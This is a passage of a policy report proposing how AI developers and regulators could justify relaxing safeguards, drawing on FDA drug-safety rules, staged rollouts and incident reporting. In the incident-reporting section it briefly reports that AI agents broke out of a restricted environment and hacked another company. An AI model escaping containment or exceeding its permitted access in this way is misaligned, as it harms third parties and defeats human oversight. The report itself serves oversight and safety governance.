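| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| FTC rules on deception | Reasonable basis for factual claims | None | Only if the FTC investigates | No general duty, but no misleading claims or omissions | None, unless an FTC order requires it |
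| FDA change control plan | Tests and pass marks set in advance | FDA approves the plan, then no further approval within it | FDA staff | Public summary of the plan; updates to users | As the plan specifies, plus ordinary device reporting |

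## A proposed standard: the evidence file, the burden of proof and the decision

No AI developer or regulator has adopted the standard proposed below. Most of its parts come from the drug and device rules: written reasons come from the REMS, pass marks fixed in advance come from the FDA's change control plans, and the check on combined effects comes from the mifepristone litigation. A company could adopt the standard now as its own policy, but a regulator would need a somewhat different version.

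### How AI differs from drugs

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, argues that the FDA's history is more useful as a set of lessons for AI than as a road map. The differences between drugs and AI affect which lessons apply to AI.

People who want to misuse an AI system adapt to its filters, so test results become outdated much sooner than those of a drug trial, and each one needs an expiry date. To give expert testers a reason to try hard, Clymer and colleagues propose paying them large sums for beating the safeguards and making sure they have no conflicting interest, such as shares in the company. They would also bar the developer from training its filters on the testers' attempts, apart from routine patching, because the filters might otherwise learn to block those particular attacks and little else.

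The developer should count harm to users separately from harm to everybody else, since a user's consent can excuse only the first. A patient who takes clozapine accepts a risk in exchange for treatment, but the victims of a biological attack neither agree to the risk nor benefit from it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that harm from AI may spread across borders, which makes matching rules between countries more important for AI than for drugs.

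A decision to relax a safeguard should cover one named combination of model, safeguards and tools, and should lapse when the developer replaces the model, unless the important tests give the same results again. A drug's molecule can stay the same for decades, so the FDA can pool the experience of everyone who takes it, but AI models change much faster. Carpenter and Ezell point out that retraining a model, or building it into a larger system, can alter its risks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Companies that build products on someone else's model may run their own filters but often lack the expertise and access to test them properly, so the developer would have to help.

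AI developers have much better records than drug regulators. The FDA had to piece together clozapine testing from insurance claims, whereas a developer can often look up the question, the answer and the filter's decision. A developer therefore has little excuse for not knowing how often it blocks harmless requests. But the records have gaps. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use the model with no data retention until it had a new system ready to store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. A developer cannot freely replay requests it does not hold, and customers who insist on privacy may use the model differently from everyone else.

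The FDA decides whether a drug company has made its case, but AI developers mostly judge their own cases. Carpenter and Ezell explain that even an honest company tests more if someone with a higher standard will judge the results, and behaves better if it will need that judge's approval again. Without such a judge, a developer in a hurry can test less. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4.

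Unlike a drug company, which can recall its tablets, a developer cannot get a model's weights back after publishing them, and anyone with a copy can try to strip out the safeguards. Publishing the weights of a restricted model should therefore count as permanently removing all its safeguards. The developer would have to show that the model is acceptable without them.

### Three tiers

The proposed standard sorts changes into three tiers by how much harm they could do and whether that harm could be repaired. Requiring the same evidence for every change would either delay trivial corrections or let dangerous changes through too easily.

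A *correction* fixes errors without changing what the developer means to block. An example is fixing a filter that stops a nurse from asking about the lethal dose of a painkiller, although the written policy allows the question. A *limited relaxation* changes what the developer means to block, but the possible harm is modest and repairable. Letting a shopping agent spend up to $20 without asking is one example, because the developer can refund mistakes. A *high-stakes relaxation* moves or removes a limit in a way that could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as letting the system answer toxicology questions from everybody.

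The test of reversibility has to apply to the harm, because switching a filter back on does not take back an answer that someone has already copied. Nearly every developer can switch a filter back on within hours, so testing only whether the developer can undo the change would put almost everything in the limited tier.

The threshold for "severe" should be much lower than in most AI policy. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft proposal to Congress that would block models only above that level of damage, or above 50 deaths or serious injuries. That may be sensible for a government ban, but it is far too high for deciding how carefully a company should examine its own change. Under the drug statute in the U.S. Code, a side effect is serious if it causes death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. A similar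 definition would put a change to how a chatbot talks to suicidal users in the high-stakes tier, even though such a change could never kill 50 people in one incident.

Developers could ignore a lower threshold, and critics could misuse it by imagining a path from any change to a death. Carpenter and Ezell warn against both mistakes. People tend to assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. Bank stress tests before 2008, for example, did not include a large enough fall in house prices. But a horrifying imagined outcome should not automatically trigger the strictest rule. A change belongs in the high-stakes tier if experts can describe a credible, step-by-step route to severe harm and the safeguard blocks one of the steps. If the experts disagree, the developer should use the higher tier.

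Safety margins need a separate rule. The developer blocks requests within a margin on purpose, so allowing them changes what the filter is meant to block. Shrinking a margin can still count as a correction if tests show that the new filter catches nearly as many harmful requests as the old one did. Without that condition, a developer could remove most of a filter's protection and call the change an improvement in accuracy.

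### The seven questions

For any change beyond a correction, the developer would write a file that answers seven questions:

1. Why did the developer impose the safeguard?
2. How much harm could the system do without it now?
3. How much of that harm does the safeguard prevent?
4. What does the safeguard cost, and who pays?
5. Which other safeguards stay in place?
6. What is the combined effect with earlier relaxations?
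7. How will the developer monitor the change, and what would bring the safeguard back?

The original reason for a safeguard determines which new facts are relevant to relaxing it. If a developer blocked a topic because tests showed the system had dangerous abilities, cheaper and better filters don't remove those abilities, though they may make the risk easier to manage. If the developer blocked it only because time for testing had run out, finishing the tests may be enough. If nobody wrote the reason down, the developer should say so and reconstruct it as well as it can, without inventing one that favours the change.

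To answer the second question, the developer tests the model with the safeguard off and compares it with tools that people already have. The answer can change over time. Clymer and colleagues note that society can become harder to harm, for instance when software companies use AI to find and fix their own flaws. A filter protects nobody once the attack it blocks has stopped working, but the developer would need evidence that most potential victims have the fix, not just that a fix exists.

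For the third question, the developer compares the old and new versions. It replays requests to test ordinary use and has experts attack both versions to test determined misuse. Where severe harm is too rare to count, it bases its argument on ability and effort instead. In either case, it sets the margin before seeing any results.

Refusals are only one drawback of a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead, which users may end up paying for. Safeguards can also harm people who have never used the system. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that stops a chemist from doing similar work today may deprive future patients of a treatment. The evidence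 file should include that loss, although the developer will rarely be able to estimate it well.

In its list of remaining safeguards, the developer should mark the ones it tested without the safeguard it wants to relax. Five safeguards are not very reassuring if they all depend on the model recognising the same kind of harmful request.

To measure the combined effect of successive changes, the developer compares the proposed version with the last fully reviewed version, rather than last month's. Four modest-looking changes that each let through 30 per cent more harmful requests would together nearly triple the number that get through. In its guidance on REMS changes, the FDA asks for a marked-up copy of the programme and the history of earlier changes. An AI developer could do the same for the rules its classifier follows, so that a reviewer sees every deleted line. It should also list changes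 that nobody thought of as relaxations, such as an upgrade to the fallback model.

In the last answer, the developer has to name the measurements, the people who will watch them and what would trigger reinstating the safeguard, all before the change takes effect. If the safeguard can't be reinstated, as with published weights, the developer has to say so, and the other six answers have to justify the change without that fallback.

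### Who decides, who reviews and what the public sees

| | Correction | Limited relaxation | High-stakes relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Both versions tested on the same requests; any rise in missed harm stays within a preset margin | All seven answers; a trial whose harms the developer can repair | All seven answers; outside experts attack both versions; comparison with weaker tools; a revised safety case |
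| Who decides | Product lead and safety lead together | An executive who does not answer for sales | Chief executive, with the agreement of a board committee |
| Who reviews | Safety staff check a sample of corrections each month | Staff who did not build the safeguard or propose the change | An outside reviewer with access to the full file |
| What the developer publishes | A dated log entry with both error rates | A summary of the file by the day of the change | A summary and the reviewer's opinion before the change |

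If a filter guards against severe harm, even a correction to it needs to be tested with harmful requests written by outsiders, because the developer's own staff know too well what the filter looks for.

Two people have to approve a correction because the person who hears the complaints is usually not the person who hears about the harm. The drug statute similarly requires officials deciding on a REMS to consult both the office that reviews the drug and the office responsible for its safety after approval.

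Under the company version, the company could relax the safeguard against the outside reviewer's advice, but it would have to publish the advice first and explain why it disagreed. This is a weaker check than approval by a regulator, though it would make a bad decision embarrassing for the company.

Finding reviewers looks easier than it did a year ago. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover secure on-site workspace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Since April 2026, Anthropic has gone further on selection by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the choice of reviewers for its Risk Reports. With few changes, both arrangements could cover the relaxation of a safeguard.

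An industry body might eventually take over the job. In September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body could compare files from several companies and notice when one had lowered its standard. But its members would be competitors and might all want the same safeguard removed, so it would need reviewers from outside the industry.

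### The burden of proof

Whoever proposes relaxing a safeguard should have to show that the change is acceptable. This is usually the developer. It holds the evidence and gains from the change, while strangers may bear the harm. If the evidence is unclear, the next step should depend on the tier. In the high-stakes tier, the safeguard stays. In the limited tier, the developer may run a small trial to find out whether the change is acceptable, because it can repair the damage. For a correction, it can collect more test requests, which may take only a day or two.

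Outsiders should be able to propose changes too. Patients and doctors have no such right under the REMS law, and blocked users have none at AI companies. A society of virologists cannot see a developer's logs, so it should not be expected to provide all seven answers. It should only have to show that the safeguard substantially hinders its members' legitimate work. The developer would then have to complete the file or explain publicly why it refuses.

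This burden biases decisions towards keeping existing safeguards. A safeguard that does nothing could stay in place for years because nobody has the time or data to prove it, as may have happened with some of the older REMS.

The developer should therefore also have to justify keeping each safeguard at scheduled reviews. The first would come three months after the safeguard takes effect, with others every six months and whenever the developer replaces the model. The REMS law's first deadline of 18 months would be too late, because an AI model may not last that long. At each review, the developer would answer the second, third and fourth questions again and decide whether to keep the safeguard, narrow it, replace it with a milder one or remove it.

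If the developer cannot justify a safeguard against limited harm, the safeguard should end after a short notice period. A safeguard against severe harm should stay even without that justification, but the developer would have to publish what evidence is missing and when it will have that evidence. Meanwhile, the developer should offer trusted access to the people who lose most from the safeguard. If the question is still unanswered after a second review, the outside reviewer would choose a test and the developer would have to run it.

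Clymer and colleagues worry that overcautious tests can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Overcautious safeguards can do the same. Users who run into pointless blocks every day may stop taking any block seriously, and some will look for workarounds.

### What does not count on its own

User complaints alone cannot justify relaxing a safeguard. They are a good way to find mistakes, and a developer that receives 500 complaints from pharmacists should read a sample of the blocked questions. But the people a safeguard protects rarely write in, and the number of complaints can change even when the filter's accuracy hasn't. It rises when a popular blogger mentions the problem and falls when frustrated users leave.

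If a system earned its clean record with the safeguard on throughout, the developer also needs evidence of what happens without it. Clozapine's low death rate has the same limitation, because it was recorded while patients' blood was being monitored.

A rival's decision may have been a mistake, so the developer would need to show that people can already get the same help from the rival's system, that they will probably still be able to in future, and that adding another source would not noticeably increase the total harm. Commercial pressure alone should not count as evidence in the file. Competition does not inevitably weaken safeguards, either. Carpenter and Ezell recall that European drug approval used to be less strict than American approval, and that Europe moved towards the stricter standard.

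### A version for a regulator

A regulator could use the same tiers and the same seven questions, much as the FDA sorts REMS changes into three classes. Developers would report corrections in a regular log. They would give the regulator 30 days' notice of limited relaxations and could proceed unless it objected. High-stakes relaxations would need approval, with a decision due within 45 days. If the regulator missed the deadline, the safeguard would stay in place, but the regulator would have to explain the delay publicly. A developer could also seek advance approval of a change control plan, as a maker of medical software can.

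The regulator would look at all the files together and judge the total risk, which no company can do for itself. It should also be able to order a developer to propose a narrower safeguard when the existing one is a heavy burden and does little good. Without that power, it would have reason to care only about harm it had allowed.

Developers that promise later evidence should face an automatic penalty if they don't deliver it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Under the proposal, a high-stakes relaxation would expire if the developer's monitoring report was more than 30 days late.

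It would be unwise to introduce all of this at once. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for FDA-style approval of advanced AI exist yet, partly because there are no well-established measures of catastrophic risk. American drug law also developed in steps. A 1906 law let the government act against drugs already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory only in 1962. An AI regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit and publish evidence files, then require approval for high-stakes changes once it had read enough files to recognize a good one. Because a catastrophe could happen before then, the regulator should have emergency power from the beginning to order a safeguard restored.

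### Is it too slow?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (an essay against requiring approval before AI models are released) gives the best-known version of this objection. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay blames delays in approving this family of drugs for thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials wait too long because they are blamed for harmful drugs but not for the patients who die waiting. It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months.

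This objection is partly right, because a six-week review would use up 9 to 14 per cent of such a model's life. But the essay is about keeping a whole product off the market, whereas here people can already use the product and are waiting only for one restriction to ease. Corrections, which are probably the most common change, would need no outside approval unless a regulator required it. For high-stakes changes, reviewers could start while the developer is still building the new filter. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology rules, which would have been long enough for outsiders to prepare their attacks. The scheduled reviews are also meant to counter the bias the essay describes, since somebody would have to count what is lost through the delay.

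The essay also argues that paperwork favours large companies and that requiring approval for tools that produce speech may violate the First Amendment. Small companies would mostly make changes in the two lower tiers, but one with a really dangerous model would have to do all the paperwork, which seems right. The constitutional objection is harder to answer. An American court might see a restraint on speech in requiring approval before a chatbot can answer more questions, which is another reason to begin with filing.

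### Would developers be less careful at launch?

If a safeguard is easy to add and hard to remove, a developer may decide not to add it. Anthropic put a very broad filter on Fable 5 because it could narrow the filter later. A strict rule on relaxing safeguards could have led it to launch with a narrower filter, which would have been worse for safety.

The proposal therefore lets a developer label part of a safeguard *provisional* when launching it. The developer would state which requests it is blocking only out of caution, what test would justify allowing them and when it expects to run the test. If the new filter passes the test, the developer could make the change at once without reviewing everything else again. The label would speed up the decision without raising the amount of harm allowed, so a developer would gain little by calling everything provisional.

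A developer could still avoid the standard by launching with almost no safeguards, because it would then have few to relax. Only rules about the first release can prevent that.

### Would the file help attackers?

The full file would list attacks that worked, so only the reviewer would see it, and only in a secure setting. The public summary needs only overall rates, the kinds of request affected, the tests and the reviewer's opinion. The developer could delay publishing a serious weakness until after fixing it. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors already include this kind of disclosure period.

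Some risk remains, because people may test a filter when they hear it has been loosened. But companies already announce such changes to please their customers, and users soon notice the ones they don't announce. In a few cases, even an overall rate might help an attacker choose between systems. In those cases, the developer could give the exact figure to the reviewer and publish only whether the filter met its margin.

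### A sample file

The table applies the seven questions to Anthropic's August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology filter. The middle column gives what Anthropic published with the change. The figures and tests in the last column are invented, to show what a complete answer could look like.

| Question | Published in August | A complete answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Why imposed | The model could give malicious users significant uplift; a broad filter allowed an earlier launch | The same, with a list of the topics blocked only as a safety margin |
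| Harm without it now | Uplift still significant | With the filter off, novices finished 9 of 20 harmless stand-in tasks, against 3 of 20 with a weaker model |
| How much it prevents | The new filter "would still generally trigger" | Of 2,000 harmful requests written by outsiders, the old filter missed 20 and the new one 22 |
| Cost, and who pays | Blocked health, classroom and clinical questions; about 85% fewer fallbacks after the change | Fallbacks fall from 100,000 a week to 15,000; students and nurses gain most, virologists nothing |
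| What stays | Blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design; fallback to Opus 5 | The same, plus trained refusals and account bans, each tested separately |
| Combined effect | Nothing | Testers compared the whole system with the June version, including the better fallback model |
| Monitoring and reinstatement | Nothing | Experts read a weekly sample; the old filter stays ready for use |

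Judging only by the published answers, the change would fall in the high-stakes tier, because it shrank a safety margin around a severe danger and was published without a miss rate. The old filter would have stayed in place until Anthropic supplied the missing answers, which it may already have had.

On the invented answers, the change could count as a correction. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to accept an increase in missed requests of at most 0.5 percentage points. The new filter missed 8 requests that the old one caught and caught 6 that the old one missed, a measured increase of 0.1 points. The top of the 95 per cent range is about 0.47 points, just under the limit, so the change passes. If the new filter had missed 30 requests instead of 22, the change would have failed, and the developer could have restored part of the safety margin and tested again on new requests.

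## Lifting a safeguard in stages and monitoring afterwards

Even with complete evidence, the case for relaxing a safeguard rests partly on a prediction, and a developer learns whether it was right only once people are using the looser system. The FDA faces the same problem when it ends a drug's safety programme (REMS). It then relies mainly on side-effect reports, insurance records and any studies it has ordered from the manufacturer.

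### How the FDA watches a drug after a removal

When the FDA ended the clozapine programme, it urged patients and doctors to report side effects to MedWatch, its reporting service. Since March 2026, such reports have gone into a single database, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA said its earlier systems were "outdated and fragmented" and had created blind spots.

Reports can reveal a problem nobody expected, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. According to FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, nobody has to prove that a drug caused the reported event, and publicity can affect how many people report. Sometimes a patient and the manufacturer both report the same event.

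Most side effects are never reported to regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for side effects and checked how many appeared in official reports. In the median study, 94 per cent were missing. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was still 85 per cent. If doctors report 6 of every 100 cases, and news that a safeguard has been removed prompts them to report 12, the count doubles even though patients are no worse off.

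The FDA's Sentinel system analyses insurance claims and health records, so it does not depend on anyone deciding to report. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that Sentinel was collecting new records for 128.7 million people. Insurers and other partners keep their patients' records, run a program that Sentinel sends them, and return only summary results. Sentinel's main weakness is that claims contain little clinical detail.

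The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a serious risk, but only after finding that side-effect reports and Sentinel's main analysis system would not be enough. Such an order can remain in force after a REMS ends. For example, the FDA (2025) ended the REMS for CAR-T therapies but kept their 15-year safety studies.

### A drug safeguard lifted in two steps

Alosetron treats severe irritable bowel syndrome in women. Its manufacturer withdrew it shortly after its approval in 2000, amid reports of ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow) and complications of constipation. The FDA allowed it back in 2002 with restrictions, which became a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) in 2010.

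In 2016 the FDA made prescriber training optional and stopped requiring doctors to put a sticker on paper prescriptions. Sentinel researchers later estimated how often women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020 developed ischaemic colitis. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the rate was consistent with the one already on the label, and the FDA used this result, along with other data, in deciding to end the programme.

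The FDA sensibly loosened part of the programme and measured the harm before deciding about the rest. But the 2016 changes applied to everyone, so the researchers had no group still under the old rules. If doctors had begun giving alosetron to healthier women, that could have hidden an increase in risk. An AI developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old safeguard for randomly chosen users.

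### Preparing the release

Suppose a shopping agent handles 10 million sessions a day, and its developer wants to let it spend up to $20 without asking. This is a limited relaxation under the proposed standard.

The developer first records a baseline. For at least four weeks, to cover paydays and weekends, it counts serious mistakes using the same methods it will use later. It also plants known mistakes on test accounts to see how many its monitoring catches. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a low count is due to a safe agent or poor monitoring.

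Next, the developer tests whether it can restore the safeguard. Staff turn the confirmation step off and on again for a group of test accounts, time how long this takes and check what happens to orders in progress. Someone on duty must have the authority to restore the step without asking the product team. The developer also has to keep maintaining the old safeguard during the release, because a misuse filter that nobody has patched for three months may have weaknesses that attackers already know.

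Then the developer drops the confirmation step for a random 1 per cent of accounts. For these accounts, the old safeguard runs in shadow mode, so the agent records every order it would once have asked about and reviewers know which orders to check first. All other accounts keep the old safeguard and serve as the holdout. If the results are acceptable at a checkpoint fixed in advance, the developer widens the release. It keeps 5 per cent of accounts on the old safeguard for some months after the last stage so that it has a comparison for later problems.

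Developers already release some systems in stages, but usually to selected groups. In June 2026 Anthropic restored Claude Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations before it reopened Fable 5 to the public. Starting with known organisations limits the danger, but how they use a system is poor evidence of how the general public will use it. When Anthropic announced its narrower biology filter in August, it did not mention a staged rollout or a comparison group.

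### How many sessions each stage needs

If a harm occurs in a share p of sessions, a developer needs about 3/p sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (the rule of three). For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, that is about 300,000 sessions.

If the developer detects only a share d of the harms, it needs

n ≈ 3/(p × d)

The developer would need 600,000 sessions if half the harms went undetected, and 5 million if it relied on customers' reports and customers reported only 6 per cent of mistakes.

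A 1 per cent release of the shopping agent produces 100,000 sessions a day, so it reaches 300,000 in three days, 600,000 in six and 5 million in 50. These timings apply only to harms that show immediately. A customer who checks her bank statement monthly will not have noticed anything by the third day.

One possible schedule, assuming that monitoring catches half the mistakes, looks like this:

| Accounts without the confirmation step | Length of stage | Sessions in the stage | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of appearing |
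|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 week | 700,000 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 5% | 2 weeks | 7 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 25% | 4 weeks | 70 million | 1 in 12 million |
| 95% | Ongoing | 9.5 million a day | Depends on how long monitoring lasts |

Seeing a harm once takes far fewer sessions than measuring whether it has become more common. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, ruling out a 50 per cent increase takes about 8.4 million sessions in each group, or 16.8 million if half the harms go undetected. Collecting 16.8 million would take 168 days at the 1 per cent stage but about a week at the 25 per cent stage. The first stage can therefore reveal a bad failure while few people are exposed, and later stages can measure smaller increases in the rate of harm.

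### Looking at the results more than once

Staff will want to check the harm counts every week, but these go up and down by chance. Suppose the developer extends the 1 per cent stage to four weeks and, based on the baseline, expects to detect three serious mistakes a week in that group. If it stopped whenever a week's count went above three, it would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping during the four weeks even if the agent were no worse than before.

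A better rule might be to stop at eight mistakes in any one week. The chance of a false alarm over four weeks would then be about 5 per cent. The rule would almost certainly catch a tripling of the true rate within those four weeks, but it would catch a doubling only about 69 per cent of the time. A lower limit would catch more real increases but cause more false alarms. The developer has to choose the limit before the release, because after a week with seven mistakes, anyone who wants to continue will find reasons why seven is acceptable.

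Repeated checks can also let a bad change through. If the developer runs a non-inferiority test at five evenly spaced points and widens the release as soon as one result is favourable, the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin rises from 2.5 to about 7 per cent. The developer should test once at each planned checkpoint and divide the 2.5 per cent chance of error among the checkpoints. Staff should be free to stop the release early if something worries them, but not to widen it early because the first week went well.

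Sentinel's standard tools let researchers rerun the same study as data accumulate, until they find a concern that needs follow-up or conclude that no further action is necessary. Sentinel's separate searches for unexpected side effects had produced two statistically significant alerts by the time of its assessment, and the FDA decided neither warranted further evaluation. An AI developer should expect false alarms too. It can restore a safeguard while it investigates, without first deciding that relaxing it was a mistake.

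### Early signs of delayed harm

Some harms take months to appear, so the developer needs an early indicator to monitor in the meantime. Doctors monitor a clozapine patient's neutrophil count because it falls before an infection sets in. A useful indicator for AI would also change before the harm occurs and be closely connected to it.

For a misuse filter, the developer could track the share of newly allowed requests that experts judge harmful, and how long outside testers take to get past the filter. It could also look for bypass methods on public forums and for accounts that reword a blocked question dozens of times. For a mental health safeguard, it could track how many users move from low mood to suicidal planning, how often the model fails to suggest help when clinicians think it should, and whether people who already rely heavily on the chatbot spend more time with it. It should also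 review complaints from relatives, because a user in crisis may not recognise the problem.

Any of these measures can mislead. Longer conversations may mean that users have become dependent on the chatbot or that it has become more useful. Comparison with the holdout group helps rule out causes that affect both groups, such as a new feature or a holiday, but someone still has to read samples of the conversations to tell dependence from usefulness.

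### What brings the safeguard back

A trigger for reinstating a safeguard needs a number or a recognisable event, a deadline, and a named person who acts on it. "We will monitor the situation closely" has none of these. The table gives invented examples of triggers for two changes: narrowing a biology filter, and no longer switching adults' emotional conversations to a more careful model.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Response |
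|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | On fresh harmful requests from outside testers, the new filter misses at least 0.5 percentage points more than the old one | Old filter back for everyone the same day |
| Biology filter | Staff confirm a serious bypass that the old filter would have stopped | Old filter back within an hour |
| Biology filter | Experts fail to read the weekly sample, or logging fails for 24 hours | No widening; old filter back if the gap lasts a week |
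| Mental health safeguard | At a planned checkpoint, suicidal planning is at least 20% more common than in the holdout, by more than chance would explain | Switching back for everyone within 24 hours |
| Mental health safeguard | Clinicians who don't know which version they are grading find at least 2 percentage points more substandard answers | Switching back for everyone within 24 hours |
| Mental health safeguard | A user dies or is seriously injured after an answer that the careful model would probably not have given | Switching back at once, pending an investigation |

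The developer should treat missing data as a trigger, because otherwise a broken monitor looks the same as a safe system.

Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a bypass of its safeguards in the most severe class. But its example of that class is a bypass that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A developer that has just loosened a filter should act much earlier, since it has a stricter version ready to switch on.

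The 20 per cent trigger for mental health is realistic for a large service. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a 1 per cent release to 9 million people, that is about 13,500 users a week. A 20 per cent increase, to 16,200, would be far more than chance would explain. The release would also expose these vulnerable people to the change, so the developer should begin only after clinicians have tested both versions in simulated conversations.

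After a trigger restores a safeguard, the developer should have to explain what set it off and start again at the first stage. Otherwise, the developer could lift the safeguard again as soon as the numbers improved, even though restoring it may have caused the improvement.

### Who should receive incident reports

Reports should go first to the person who can restore the safeguard, then to the outside reviewer who saw the evidence file. Serious incidents should also go to a government body, since a single company may not recognise a pattern across several developers.

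In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared what companies disclosed about incident reporting. OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

Governments have since begun to require reports. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). The public can also report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws covering incident reporting at the most advanced AI companies: California, New York and Illinois.

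But the threshold for reporting is high. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Fortune*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If an AI system can hack another company without triggering a report, a modest rise in harm after a developer loosens a filter almost certainly won't trigger one either.

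Incident reports also have to include too little detail. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required details as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A developer should also have to state which safeguards it had relaxed in the previous year, and whether the earlier versions of those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Without this information, officials could receive five reports about the same relaxed filter and not see the connection.

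Outsiders will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The FDA, by contrast, lets the public search side-effect reports and regularly publishes a list of possible new risks. Some secrecy is reasonable for AI, since a detailed report could show others how to repeat an attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

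The 15-day limit is also too long for a staged release. On the schedule above, a developer could discover a serious incident on the second day and widen the release from 1 to 5 per cent before its report was due. The standard should require the developer to tell the outside reviewer about the incident within 24 hours and to stop widening the release until the reviewer has replied.

### When the model changes

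The schedule above takes seven weeks to reach 95 per cent of accounts, and a developer may replace the model before then. Sessions with the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the count has to restart from zero.

The developer should avoid changing the model and the safeguard for the same users on the same day, because if harm then increased, it could not tell which change was responsible. It can instead give everyone the new model with the old safeguard, record a new baseline, repeat the tests with replayed requests and expert attacks, and then restart the rollout at 1 per cent. Users who already had the looser version would temporarily lose it. A developer that replaces its model every month might never finish the schedule, and would have to replace the model less often or keep the safeguard.

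### What the developer cannot log

Monitoring depends on records that users may not want a company to keep. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 requests for 30 days for safety monitoring and does not train on them. That is long enough to investigate a mistaken purchase, but if police ask in November about a conversation from June, the developer may have no records left to examine.

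A developer can keep the safeguard's decision, the date and the model version for longer than the conversation. For business customers who do not let it store anything, it could copy Sentinel and send them a program that runs the old filter on their own records and returns only totals. This protects privacy, but the developer's experts cannot read the disputed requests, and a customer who is misusing the system could return false totals. If monitoring is impossible, the developer should leave the old safeguard on.

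### Misuse too dangerous to test in stages

Relaxing a safeguard for 1 per cent of users first reduces the harm from a mistake only if that harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose 1,000 people would seriously misuse a model's answers about virology. A random 1 per cent release would reach about ten of them, and those ten could pass the answers on to the others.

For this kind of safeguard, the developer has to determine whether lifting it would cause harm before the first stage, by having experts attack the system and by comparing it with weaker tools. It can then extend access to the most trusted users first, starting with vetted researchers, and repeat the attacks before adding each new group. A release to randomly chosen users can still reveal software faults and harmless questions that the filter wrongly blocks. But giving the answers to a random 1 per cent of users requires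 evidence that would justify giving them to everybody.
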